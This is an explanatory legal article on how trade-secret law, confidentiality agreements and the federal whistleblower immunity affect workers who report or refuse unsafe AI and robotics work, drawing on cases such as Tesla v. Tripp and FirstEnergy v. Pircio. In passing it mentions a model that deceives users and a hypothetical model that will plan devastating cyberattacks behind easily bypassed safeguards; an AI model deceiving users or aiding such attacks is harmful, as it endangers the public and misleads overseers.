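# Trade-secret defences for technology workers who report or refuse unsafe AI and robotics work

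## What stops a technology worker from revealing an unsafe system?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots keep much of what they know about those products confidential, with the help of two bodies of law. Trade-secret law protects valuable information against people who take or reveal it without permission. Contract law enforces the confidentiality agreements that workers sign when they join or leave a company. Both can apply to safety warnings. A company can sue an engineer who tells a newspaper that a robot's emergency stop sometimes fails, even if the engineer is right and went to every manager first.

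That engineer is a whistleblower, meaning a current or former worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it. A whistleblower's risk depends on what they disclosed, who received it, what they had signed and which country's law applies. The United States comes first because most of the companies developing the most advanced AI models have their headquarters in California.

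### What counts as a trade secret

An American company can sue under a federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), or under state law, which in almost every state follows a model text called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The legal scholar Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describes the two as almost identical in substance. The federal definition, in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers business, scientific, technical and engineering information in nearly any form. Such information is a trade secret if

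- its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and
- it has independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Neither condition is hard to meet. Sprankling cites a standard under which the advantage over rivals need only be "more than trivial". The official comments on the uniform act list ordinary precautions that courts have accepted as reasonable, such as telling employees that a secret exists and limiting access to those who need it.

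Model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training that determine how it behaves, easily qualify as trade secrets because they are expensive to produce, developers guard them, and a rival could run a stolen copy. Training methods also qualify, unless others in the field already know them. Sensor data collected by a fleet of robots qualifies if a competitor would have to spend time and money gathering its own.

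Incident logs can contain both public and secret information. Watching a product in public use is a proper way to learn about it, so a collision on a public street is not a secret, but the car's internal record of the seconds before it may well be. Similar reasoning applies to a flaw in a chatbot that anyone can use. Courts now judge whether information is "readily ascertainable" by what a person could discover, but Sprankling expects them to start judging it by what an AI system could discover. If they do, a flaw that an outsider's AI could quickly find would be hard to protect as a trade secret.

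### Does a bad safety result have value because it is secret?

Test results matter most to a whistleblower, and they are the hardest to classify. The comments on the uniform act favour the employer, because under them information can have commercial value "from a negative viewpoint", for example when long and expensive research proves that a process will not work. An AI company's finding that a costly training method failed to stop a model from deceiving its users would fit that description, since a rival who learned of it could skip the experiment.

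In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto argued before the Supreme Court that the Environmental Protection Agency would be taking its property by disclosing health and safety data that the company had submitted. The Court accepted that such data could be trade secrets and that the government could have to compensate the owner for disclosing some of them. But in a footnote, it limited this to the loss of a competitive edge, as when rivals use the data to register or improve their own products. If sales fall because the data reveal harmful side effects, the loss comes from consumers valuing the product less and is not the taking of a trade secret.

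Together, the comment and the footnote suggest a rough test of whether a competitor would learn anything it could use. A competitor would learn very little from hearing that a home robot does not always stop for a child, but it might learn a lot from the test design and sensor traces behind that statement. This is a problem for the whistleblower, because such detail makes a warning credible. The footnote is also weaker support than it looks, because *Monsanto* concerned compensation from the government, and a judge hearing an employer's claim against a worker could decline to apply the same reasoning.

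Companies claim safety material as trade secrets, and sometimes they succeed. In October 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles told Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, that someone had used the state's public-records law to request records of its application. Waymo supplied redacted copies. The requester challenged the redactions, and the department said it would release everything unless a court stopped it, according to O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022). Waymo went to court to protect, among other things, the workings of its emergency backup system and its internal processes for assessing and fixing the circumstances that lead to collisions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022).

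On 22 February 2022, a Sacramento judge granted a preliminary injunction that let Waymo withhold what Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets* called "some of the safety data" for its vehicles. The ruling is a weak precedent because the person who wanted the records never tried to join the case. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) reported that this appeared to be a key factor in the outcome.

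### What an employer can do about a disclosure

The legal wrong is called misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breaking a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. The definition does not require the worker to profit or to take a document out of the building. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, even facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets.

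The secret's owner, or a company licensed to use it, has three years to sue after it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it. A court can forbid further disclosure and award the owner's actual loss plus any unjust gain by the defendant, or set a reasonable royalty instead. If the defendant acted "willfully and maliciously", the court can also award up to twice that amount in additional damages, plus the owner's legal fees. Under the version of the chapter that WIPO publishes, a judge can, in extraordinary circumstances, order federal officers to seize property such as a laptop before the worker has heard of the case. A hearing must normally follow within seven days.

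A worker who discloses a trade secret for reasons of conscience may still be found to have acted "maliciously". The National Law Review describes a case about stolen source code in which the court, following Virginia law, took the term to mean "acting consciously in disregard of another person's rights". A whistleblower who discloses information knowing that an agreement forbids it could meet that definition, whatever their motive.

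Prosecutors have a harder task. To prove the federal crime of trade-secret theft, they must show that the defendant meant to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) also stresses this requirement. The maximum sentence is ten years. Economic espionage, a separate offence, covers secrets taken to benefit a foreign government and carries up to fifteen years and a $5 million fine. A worker who sends test results to a regulator out of alarm ordinarily enriches nobody, so the wording of the law seems to make a theft charge difficult, though the charge would be easier to support if the worker sold the same file to a rival.

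A civil suit is the more likely danger, as Martin Tripp's case illustrates. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada recounted the events in *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (2020). Tesla hired Tripp in October 2017 as a process technician at its Nevada factory. He grew worried about the amount of scrap on his assembly line, complained to managers and twice emailed Elon Musk, the chief executive. In May 2018 he wrote to several reporters that scrap was much higher than Tesla had disclosed and that the company was further from its target of 5,000 Model 3 cars a week than Musk had stated. He also alleged that Musk had changed manufacturing processes for speed and that the changes had created safety problems such as smoking batteries.

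*Business Insider* published two articles that drew on Tripp's material. Tesla traced him through the audit logs of its factory software, dismissed him on 19 June and sued him the next day. It alleged violations of federal and state trade-secret law and a Nevada computer-crime statute, as well as breach of contract and of the duty of loyalty. Tripp considered himself a whistleblower, while Tesla saw a leaker who had misread the data. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Whistleblower or Trade Secret Thief* (2018) observed that the complaint did not identify the specific secrets at stake.

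The judge rejected Tesla's largest demand, about $167 million for a fall in its share price. Tesla's own expert could not say that the articles had caused the fall, the price had recovered by the next trading day, and the company had not argued that it lost revenue or customers. The remaining demands were smaller but still serious for a technician: $261,919 in investigation costs, punitive damages, and an injunction allowing Tesla to inspect Tripp's devices. The computer-crime claim also survived because, although Tripp had permission to see the data, he had admitted that he did not have permission to share it.

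*Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up* (Burnson, 2020) reports that the dispute ended in a proposed settlement. Tripp agreed to pay $400,000, owed a further $25,000 for revealing information despite a judge's order, and admitted violating trade-secret law and his confidentiality agreements. No jury decided whether scrap figures were trade secrets, or whether the smoking batteries should have counted in his favour.

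Unlike Tripp's case, the typical trade-secret suit in the AI industry concerns an engineer who left for a competitor. By 2026 AI companies were regularly bringing trade-secret suits. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributed the trend to fierce competition for engineers and the relative weakness of other intellectual property protection for AI. Sprankling explains that weakness partly by the fact that nobody can patent an invention that an AI made without a significant human contribution, so secrecy may be the only protection left.

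Employers have a reasonable case for restricting disclosure. If the law excused every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights by hiring one person with access to them. LawAI, a legal research institute, takes this danger seriously in its guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, and adds that publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help someone else reproduce it. Any exception for whistleblowers has to avoid protecting people who take trade secrets to a competitor.

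### How contracts reach further

If the information was not a trade secret, a trade-secret claim fails, but a contract claim may still succeed. In a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a worker promises not to reveal information that the employer treats as confidential, whether or not it would be useful to a rival. A broadly drafted NDA can cover the name of the executive who overruled the safety team or the date on which the company decided to skip a test, though both are probably worthless to competitors.

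A non-disparagement clause goes further because it is a promise not to criticise. It can cover an opinion, or a remark about something already reported in the newspapers.

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign exit agreements with very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement promises. Anyone who refused stood to lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. By LawAI's account, the terms would have barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even if they relied on public facts and disclosed nothing confidential, a restriction that no trade-secret claim could impose.

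OpenAI apologised quickly and, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), promised not to enforce the disputed terms. LawAI also records a promise to remove them from future contracts. Both accounts note that the law that had allowed these terms did not change. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but a worker deciding whether to speak cannot count on that, and the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to keep them quiet.

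A few weeks after the news, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. Lawyers for the OpenAI workers also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, arguing that the company's NDAs broke securities rules. The open letter's signatories raised a problem that better exit paperwork would not solve. Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, they wrote, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated."

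Bullock and Arnold give an example of what the signatories had in mind. A company finds in a routine internal test that its new model, with a little prompting, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. Whether any of this was illegal is highly uncertain. In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for reporting it confidentially to the government would have any legal recourse. Legislators have since worked to close this gap, notably with SB 53, California's 2025 statute on developers of the most advanced models.

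### Four kinds of legal help

Four rules, often grouped together as "whistleblower protection", can each help a worker against a different threat.

- An immunity means that nobody can hold a person liable for a defined act. The DTSA contains one for certain confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials or lawyers.
- A public-interest defence excuses a disclosure because the public interest in it outweighs the interest in secrecy. A judge does the weighing after the event, so the worker has to speak first and find out later. British and European law make use of this idea. The federal trade-secret chapter in the United States has no such exception.
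- Anti-retaliation protection forbids an employer to dismiss or punish a worker for a protected disclosure. LawAI regards section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers reports of legal violations to the government or inside the company, as the most important existing example for AI workers. A rule of this kind does not by itself bar a trade-secret claim.
- A rule that voids a contract term takes away the employer's power to enforce a promise of silence. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would prevent any contract from waiving the rights that the bill creates.

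Suppose an engineer at a privately owned AI company outside California believes the company is breaking a state consumer-protection law by advertising a model as safety-tested. She sends the failed test report in confidence to the state attorney general, solely to report the suspected violation. The federal immunity protects her from a trade-secret claim over that report. The company may still be able to dismiss her, because no general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation, and state laws vary. It may also try to sue her for breaching her NDA, since the immunity refers to liability under trade-secret law and does not mention contracts. If the attorney general does nothing and she then gives the report to a newspaper, the immunity does not cover that disclosure.

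### Refusing without revealing

A conscientious objector here means a worker who refuses on moral grounds to take part in a project, whether or not they disclose anything. Someone who declines to train a targeting model for an armed drone, and says nothing outside the company, has not revealed a secret or broken an NDA, but risks losing their job. An immunity or a public-interest defence does not protect against dismissal, and whistleblower statutes mainly cover disclosures, so they may not cover a silent refusal. An objector who publicly explains the refusal and gives details of the project also takes on a whistleblower's legal risks.

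## What does the US federal immunity for whistleblowers cover?

Since 11 May 2016, federal law has given American workers immunity from trade-secret liability when they disclose an employer's trade secret to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure must be made in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Congress put this immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) because the protection judges had previously developed was too uncertain to rely on.

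### The older public-policy exception

Before 2016, American judges sometimes excused a person who had revealed a trade secret if the disclosure served a significant public interest. They reasoned that a company should not be able to use the courts to hide its own wrongdoing. The Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, an influential 1995 summary of the law, made this privilege depend on the circumstances of each case, including the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person had obtained the information.

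A worker could not predict how a judge would weigh those factors. Peter Menell, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (2016), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that an employee who gave documents to the government could be sued for breaching an NDA even if the public never saw them and the secret stayed safe. The employee would probably need a lawyer to work out the risk, which cost money and could increase the exposure. Companies had also started suing the lawyers. Menell added that most potential whistleblowers did not know the privilege existed.

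Federal legislation offered little more protection. An older version of *18 USC 1833* has an exception for reporting a suspected violation to a government body, but only if that body has lawful authority over the violation. The exception did not cover a worker who reported to the wrong agency or showed the documents to a lawyer first. It also applied only to the federal chapter, which was then mainly a criminal law, so it gave no protection against civil suits under state law, the usual kind of trade-secret suit before 2016.

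### Menell's proposal

Menell (2017), in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, proposed a way to protect whistleblowers' reports without weakening trade secrets. Menell accepts that companies need non-disclosure agreements, because a company that shares its secrets without one may lose trade-secret protection. But these routine agreements can also silence the people best placed to reveal illegal activity, who already risk their careers, savings and health insurance by speaking. Menell's blog post quotes a study of 230 corporate frauds on how surprising it is "that some talk at all."

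Menell then looked at who receives the information. A trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it, and a report to a prosecutor need not have that effect. Federal officials are accountable for unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets, lawyers must keep their clients' confidences, and courts have long accepted sensitive evidence under seal, where the public cannot read it. If the law excuses disclosure only to these people, the government can get its evidence while the company keeps its secret. Menell called this a "sealed disclosure/trusted intermediary" exception. It lets workers follow a known procedure instead of guessing how a judge will later weigh the public interest.

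The proposal also required companies to describe the exception prominently in their NDAs. Workers who read the notice would know they could report and would have a reason to do it carefully. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule set a partial precedent by forbidding employers from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency.

Menell's proposal depends on the conduct being plainly illegal and on an agency existing to receive the report. Both conditions hold in cases like his examples, which were financial scandals such as Enron, WorldCom and Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, but they may not hold for an unsafe AI system.

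The trade-secrets bill that Senators Hatch and Coons introduced in July 2015 had no immunity for whistleblowers. A draft of Menell's article then reached congressional staff working on the bill. On 28 January 2016 Senators Leahy and Grassley offered an immunity amendment, and the committee adopted it unanimously by voice vote, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016). The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, had endorsed the idea the month before as "an important legislative fix", the Whistleblowers Blog (2016) reported. The Senate passed the bill on 4 April and the House on 27 April. Menell says the immunity section "implements the proposals" in the article.

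### The conditions, one by one

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code bars criminal and civil liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law", so an employer cannot avoid the immunity by suing under a state statute. Most of the difficulty lies in the conditions a disclosure must meet.

The immunity covers any individual, not only employees. A contractor who labels training data or an outside tester hired to attack a company's model can use it.

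The statute does not define what it means to disclose a trade secret "in confidence". A private letter to an investigator, marked confidential, would be the safest case. Testimony at a televised hearing would be hard to describe as confidential, even though it is given to officials.

The immunity covers disclosure to a government official or an attorney. The official can work for federal, state or local government, and no longer needs authority over the particular violation. Disclosure can be indirect, so a lawyer can pass the documents on. The permitted recipients do not include managers, journalists, academic researchers, safety organisations or foreign governments. An engineer in San Francisco who sends test results to the European Commission's AI Office has not disclosed them to a "Federal, State, or local government official", even if the office regulates the model.

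The disclosure must be made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating" a suspected violation of law. Employers' lawyers have argued about "solely" more than any other word. A strict reading could exclude anyone who also hoped for a reward or held a grudge.

The immunity covers reports of a **suspected violation of law**. The worker does not have to be right, and the statute does not specify how strong the grounds for suspicion must be. The violation can be of any kind of law, including laws against fraud, pollution and discrimination. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal has therefore looked to the immunity as a way to expose biased algorithms. The immunity does not cover reports of a danger that the worker believes is lawful.

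A separate provision covers trade secrets in a complaint or other document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. The "solely" condition does not apply to these filings. Under another provision, workers who sue an employer for retaliating against them for reporting a suspected violation can show the trade secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, if they file every document containing it under seal and otherwise disclose it only under a court order.

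Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. A cross-reference to the company's policy on reporting suspected violations is enough. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated after the law took effect.

The penalty for leaving out the notice is mild. In a federal trade-secret suit against a worker who wasn't given the notice, the employer cannot recover its legal fees or the extra damages for wilful and malicious conduct, but it can still win ordinary damages and an injunction. The worker keeps the immunity even without the notice, though it is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it.

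### How courts have applied the immunity

The first reported ruling went against the worker. Timothy Loftus had worked for the insurer Unum since 1985 and was a director of disability benefits. In September 2016 Unum's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how it handled claims. Later that week he carried several boxes of documents and a laptop out of the office after hours. He returned the laptop when Unum asked for it but kept the documents. His lawyer told the company that the documents might be evidence in government inquiries and that Loftus had removed them so nobody could destroy them.

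Unum sued, and Loftus asked the court to dismiss the trade-secret claims because he had given the documents to his attorney. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must accept the suing party's factual allegations as true and decide whether they would support a claim. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the claims because the record did not show which documents Loftus had taken, whether he had given all of them to his lawyer or whether he planned to use them for anything else. The judge also granted Unum an injunction. Seyfarth Shaw's *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016) interpreted the ruling to mean that a defendant must present evidence to justify the immunity. The case ended by agreement in February 2017, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, so the court never decided whether the immunity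 protected Loftus.

The worker won in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), though on unusual facts. A former employee of the drug company Lannett had sued it for discrimination. She had kept her work laptop after losing her job, and she gave documents from it to her attorney and then to the other side, more than 22,000 pages in all, according to an account on vLex. Lannett filed a trade-secret counterclaim, which a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed at the pleading stage, before any trial. Mintz's *District Court Grants Protection under DTSA Whistleblower Immunity for First Time* (2018) welcomed the ruling as guidance on when the immunity may apply.

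*Christian* probably offers limited guidance. The employee had produced the documents under a court order, and Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggested that Lannett should not have tried to present her compliance as misappropriation. Foley & Lardner also doubted that the judges in *Unum* and *Christian* disagreed about the law. On this view, Loftus might have done better to file an answer giving his own account and then ask for judgment, because his motion to dismiss left the judge with only Unum's version of events.

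Later workers ran into the same problem. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), an employee in California had used her employer's confidential information in complaints to a state agency, but the judge could not tell what the complaints were about or whether she had made them in confidence. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen, Inc.* (Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2020), a man suing over his dismissal had emailed company documents to himself. The pleadings did not establish that he had passed them to a lawyer or taken them to investigate unlawful conduct.

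Even filing a whistleblower suit may not be enough to end a trade-secret claim early. In *Argos v. Young*, the worker's attorney had filed one, which later failed. The company alleged that much of what the worker took was unrelated to that suit, and the court let the trade-secret claim continue, as Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update Court Addresses Immunity Defense* explains. The judges in these cases could not yet tell whether the worker had immunity, so the worker had to keep paying a lawyer.

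The most thorough opinion is *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that tested internal controls at the energy company FirstEnergy. In July 2020 the indictment of the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Clearsulting dismissed Pircio on 30 July. According to the companies, he then downloaded 57 confidential FirstEnergy files, some unrelated to his work. He gave files to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC.

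Judge J. Philip Calabrese dismissed both the federal and the Ohio trade-secret claims. The companies had argued that Pircio might not have acted "solely" to report wrongdoing, and that evidence exchanged before trial could reveal other motives. The judge called this speculation. Even if Pircio's motives were not entirely pure, the complaint did not allege that he had shown the files to anyone except his lawyer and, through the lawyer, the government.

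The companies also argued that they could still sue over the downloading, because the immunity covers the "disclosure" of a trade secret. Calabrese disagreed. The statute's definition of "improper means" does not mention exceeding one's permitted access to a computer system, and it would make little sense to protect a whistleblower for handing over a secret but not for obtaining it. Other laws can still apply to copying files, and the statute expressly preserves liability for acts "otherwise prohibited by law", such as gaining unlawful access to material.

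The judge did agree with the companies on procedure, ruling that immunity is an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and establish. Courts rarely dismiss a case on such a defence before seeing evidence. Pircio succeeded because the companies had attached his lawyer's letter to their complaint. In it, the lawyer stated that Pircio had shared the documents only with counsel and, through counsel, with government officials, and the companies had alleged nothing to contradict this. Other employers can leave such a letter out of their complaints, which would make early dismissal harder to win.

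Pircio's victory was also incomplete, because once the federal claims were gone, the judge declined to hear the remaining state-law claims. These included part of the contract claim, a claim under Ohio's computer-access law and Pircio's own claims for wrongful dismissal. Either side could bring them again in an Ohio court. Since all these rulings come from trial courts, judges elsewhere can interpret the immunity differently.

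### Does immunity mean freedom from a lawsuit?

Menell objected to the *Unum* ruling within a month, in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He argued that a defence helps a person win a lawsuit, whereas an immunity should end the lawsuit at the start. He relied on *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), a Supreme Court case about an officer accused of excessive force. The Court described the officer's protection as an "immunity from suit" rather than a "mere defense", and wanted judges to resolve such questions as early as possible.

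Menell's practical point is stronger than the analogy. A worker considering whether to report fraud fears the cost of litigation as well as the final judgment. If an employer can keep a case going just by questioning the worker's purpose, it can impose that cost on anyone, and a worker who wins two years later may still be worse off than a colleague who kept quiet.

Menell proposed a different burden of proof. Once a worker swears that they disclosed the documents in confidence, to a permitted recipient and solely for a permitted purpose, the trade-secret claim should fail unless the employer produces concrete evidence to the contrary. The *Unum* judge had held Loftus's failure to file a whistleblower suit against him, but Menell replied that "virtually all whistleblower cases begin this way." Under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud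 against it, the whistleblower files in secret so that officials can investigate before the company finds out.

The injunction troubled Menell even more. It required Loftus and his lawyer to hand all the Unum documents to the court, destroy their copies and state under oath who else had received any. They could not give the documents to a third party without the court's permission, and Menell assumed that this included the government. If so, the order stopped Loftus from making the report that the statute protects, and let Unum learn what investigators might already have.

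The judges' position also has some merit. An employer's complaint will seldom contain the facts needed to tell whether an employee disclosed secrets "in confidence" and "solely" for a protected purpose. An engineer leaving for a competitor with a drive full of source code could show some of it to a lawyer and claim immunity for everything. Loftus had taken boxes of papers, many containing policyholders' personal information, and Unum did not know what was in them. Virginia Qui Tam Law's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Litigation in Federal Courts* (2016), a blog post by a lawyer who follows whistleblower suits, calls the result unsurprising and concludes that "being a whistleblower is not without risks."

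The statute's wording does not settle the argument. The heading "Immunity" favours Menell, but the operative phrase is that an individual "shall not be held" liable, and a court can comply with that at the end of a case as well as at the start. Menell also helped to inspire the provision he is defending, and judges have no duty to adopt his account of its purpose.

His rule about sworn statements still looks workable, because a court can apply it without examining the whole dispute. The court can ask who received the documents and why, and decide later whether they prove any wrongdoing. Loftus and his lawyer each filed a sworn statement on 27 December 2016, three weeks after the ruling. A judge who called for such statements first could decide many immunity claims in weeks, and could still let the employer proceed if it had evidence of a leak to a competitor.

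### What the immunity leaves out

The most serious limit for AI workers is that the immunity covers only reports of a suspected "violation of law". If no law forbids releasing the model in the earlier example, which will plan cyberattacks, a worker who confidentially warns a federal official about it is not reporting a violation, and the immunity does not apply. Misdescribing the model's test results to customers could be consumer fraud, however, and misdescribing them to investors could be securities fraud. A worker who suspects either can report it. But a worker who writes "I don't think this is illegal, but it could kill people" has given the employer an argument against immunity.

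Asking a lawyer is somewhat safer. A worker who suspects a violation and asks a lawyer whether a statute covers the problem is arguably "investigating" it, even if the lawyer says no. But in the rulings above, no court considered this argument for a safety hazard. New legal duties for AI developers also help, because a worker can report a breach of them as a violation.

The immunity does not cover disclosure to the public. Martin Tripp, who sent Tesla's scrap figures to reporters, could not have used it for that disclosure, however serious the problem of smoking batteries was. The Senate Judiciary Committee added a footnote stating that the new law should not restrict the press's First Amendment rights, citing a Supreme Court decision that protects journalists who publish information somebody else obtained illegally. That protection does not excuse an employee who broke a duty of secrecy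 to supply the story.

Keeping disclosures confidential makes sense if the recipient acts on them. Menell's article has a section on whistleblowing when the intermediary is not trustworthy. Military robotics is a clear example, because the government may be the customer for the unsafe machine. The worker can try a different official, perhaps at another agency or in a state government, but if none acts, the statute offers no further step.

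Having mixed purposes may also put a whistleblower's immunity at risk, though this is less certain. Under the reading in *Pircio*, a whistleblower can resent the company and still have immunity, as long as the documents go only to permitted recipients. Using the secrets for another purpose is riskier. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), the defendant had given information about suspected health-care fraud to a lawyer and the Department of Justice. The plaintiffs alleged that he had also used their secrets to attract patients and encourage malpractice claims. The court protected the disclosures but not the other alleged uses.

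A safety researcher is more likely to have a political purpose. She might, for example, send a state senator test results that suggest her company has broken a consumer-protection law, and urge the senator to write a stricter one. The senator is plausibly a government official, but the researcher wants to change the law as well as report a violation. A judge who followed *Pircio* might excuse her because she shared the information only with the senator, but one who read "solely" literally might not.

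The last large gap in the immunity is liability for breach of contract. In his January 2016 blog post, Menell wrote that the exception would assure workers "that they do not violate their NDAs" by consulting a lawyer about a report to the government, but the provision Congress enacted refers only to liability under trade-secret law. Judge Calabrese blocked Clearsulting's contract claim so far as it concerned protected disclosures, but he did so because Pircio's employment agreement incorporated the immunity. A worker whose contract leaves it out cannot count on the same result. The employer may lose some remedies under the DTSA for omitting the notice, but the statute does not penalise the omission in a contract suit.

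Employers can also bring other claims. In *Unum*, the judge thought the company would probably succeed in its claim for conversion, the civil wrong of taking someone else's property, according to IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020). In *Bodor*, a claim under the federal computer-crime statute survived the employee's motion to dismiss.

Confidentiality agreements matter most because they cover so much. Hrdy and Seaman examined agreements from federal trade-secret cases and found that many protected far more than trade-secret law does, including publicly available information and employees' general knowledge and skill. Lanza (2026), a student note, argues that courts could enforce such agreements more narrowly without endangering companies' most valuable information, because other areas of law already protect most of it.

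Oddly, the immunity applies more clearly to a confidential report when the information is more valuable to competitors, because that information is more likely to be a trade secret. If the information is merely embarrassing, the employer can sue under the NDA instead, and the worker faces much the same uncertainty about public policy that Congress was trying to remove in 2016.

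## May a worker copy files to prove a danger?

A worker who warns an official about an unsafe system will usually want to attach evidence, which usually belongs to the employer. The federal immunity protects the confidential report, but before making it the worker may have opened a restricted folder, copied a file, emailed it home and kept it there for months. Any of those acts can break a law or a contract, even if the report itself is lawful.

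Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)(5), the immunity does not authorise an act that another law prohibits, or limit liability for it, unless the section expressly provides otherwise. The statute gives the example of "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". An engineer who uses a colleague's password to get a test report and then sends it to a prosecutor may have immunity for sending the report but not for using the password.

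The law is less clear for an engineer who had permission to open the report but not to copy it. In *Pircio*, Judge Calabrese held that the immunity also defeats a trade-secret claim over the copying. Employers can still rely on the NDA, property claims such as conversion, and computer-crime statutes. The federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who "exceeds authorized access". The National Whistleblower Center (2020) warned the Supreme Court that a broad reading of those words would defeat the laws Congress had passed to encourage whistleblowers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, so misusing a file they are allowed to open is not enough. State computer-crime laws can cover more conduct, as Tripp found in Nevada.

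### Can the employer fire someone for taking documents?

The leading cases on taking documents are about discrimination and fraud, and they concern different legal questions. In some, the court decided whether an employer could fire the worker, in others whether it could sue the worker, and in one whether the state could prosecute. A worker could win on one of these questions and lose on another.

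Kathleen Niswander worked for the Cincinnati Insurance Company and had joined a class action over women's pay. She gave her lawyers documents that might relate to the case, along with confidential customer files that she thought would jog her memory about retaliation, according to the Ohio Employer Law Blog (2008). The company found out and fired her in December 2005 for breaking its privacy policy, code of conduct and conflict-of-interest policy.

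She sued for retaliation. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Ohio, considered whether handing over the documents had been reasonable under the circumstances. Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case* (2008) describes a test with six factors:

- how the employee obtained the documents
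- who received them
- what they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to the employee's claim
- why the employee handed them over
- how far the employer's privacy policy extended
- whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

The court ruled against Niswander, holding that federal law did not protect her conduct, so the company was free to dismiss her (Hapner Law, 2008). She had a fair case on the first two factors, because she had acquired the files through her job and gave them to her lawyers. But she wanted the customer files to jog her memory, not to prove anything, and a list of names and dates might have worked as well.

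Joyce Quinlan copied far more and won her case. She was executive director of human resources at Curtiss-Wright, an engineering company, and believed it had promoted a less qualified man over her because of her sex. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp.* (2010), she looked for a pattern of discrimination in files that her job allowed her to open. She copied more than 1,800 pages, some containing colleagues' salaries and Social Security numbers, and gave them to her lawyers, who had not known she was copying files. After suing, she copied her new supervisor's performance evaluation, and her lawyers used it when they questioned him under oath. Curtiss-Wright then fired her, accusing her of theft and breach of company policies.

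The New Jersey court built on the *Niswander* factors by telling judges to also consider the strength of the employee's reason for copying, the broad purposes of anti-discrimination law, and a ruling's effect on the balance between employers' and employees' rights. Wilentz's *What Can Employers Do About Document Theft?* (2018) explains that an employee who got the documents in the normal course of the job has a stronger case than one who snooped around the office.

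The court held that the law did not protect Quinlan's copying of the evaluation but did protect her lawyers' use of it, as Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim* explains. She could therefore win if the company had fired her over that use, and the court reinstated the jury's verdict for her. It also warned other employees that "the risk of self-help is high", because a jury might decide that their employer had fired them for taking documents.

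A worker who takes files can also face criminal charges. Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk at a New Jersey school board, sued the board for discrimination. According to prosecutors, she had taken 367 confidential student records, including 69 originals. Her lawyer gave copies to the board's lawyers when they asked for documents. The board told the county prosecutor, and a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to dismiss the charges because *Quinlan* dealt with retaliation claims, not criminal law. Saavedra could still argue at trial that she honestly believed she had a right to take the records.

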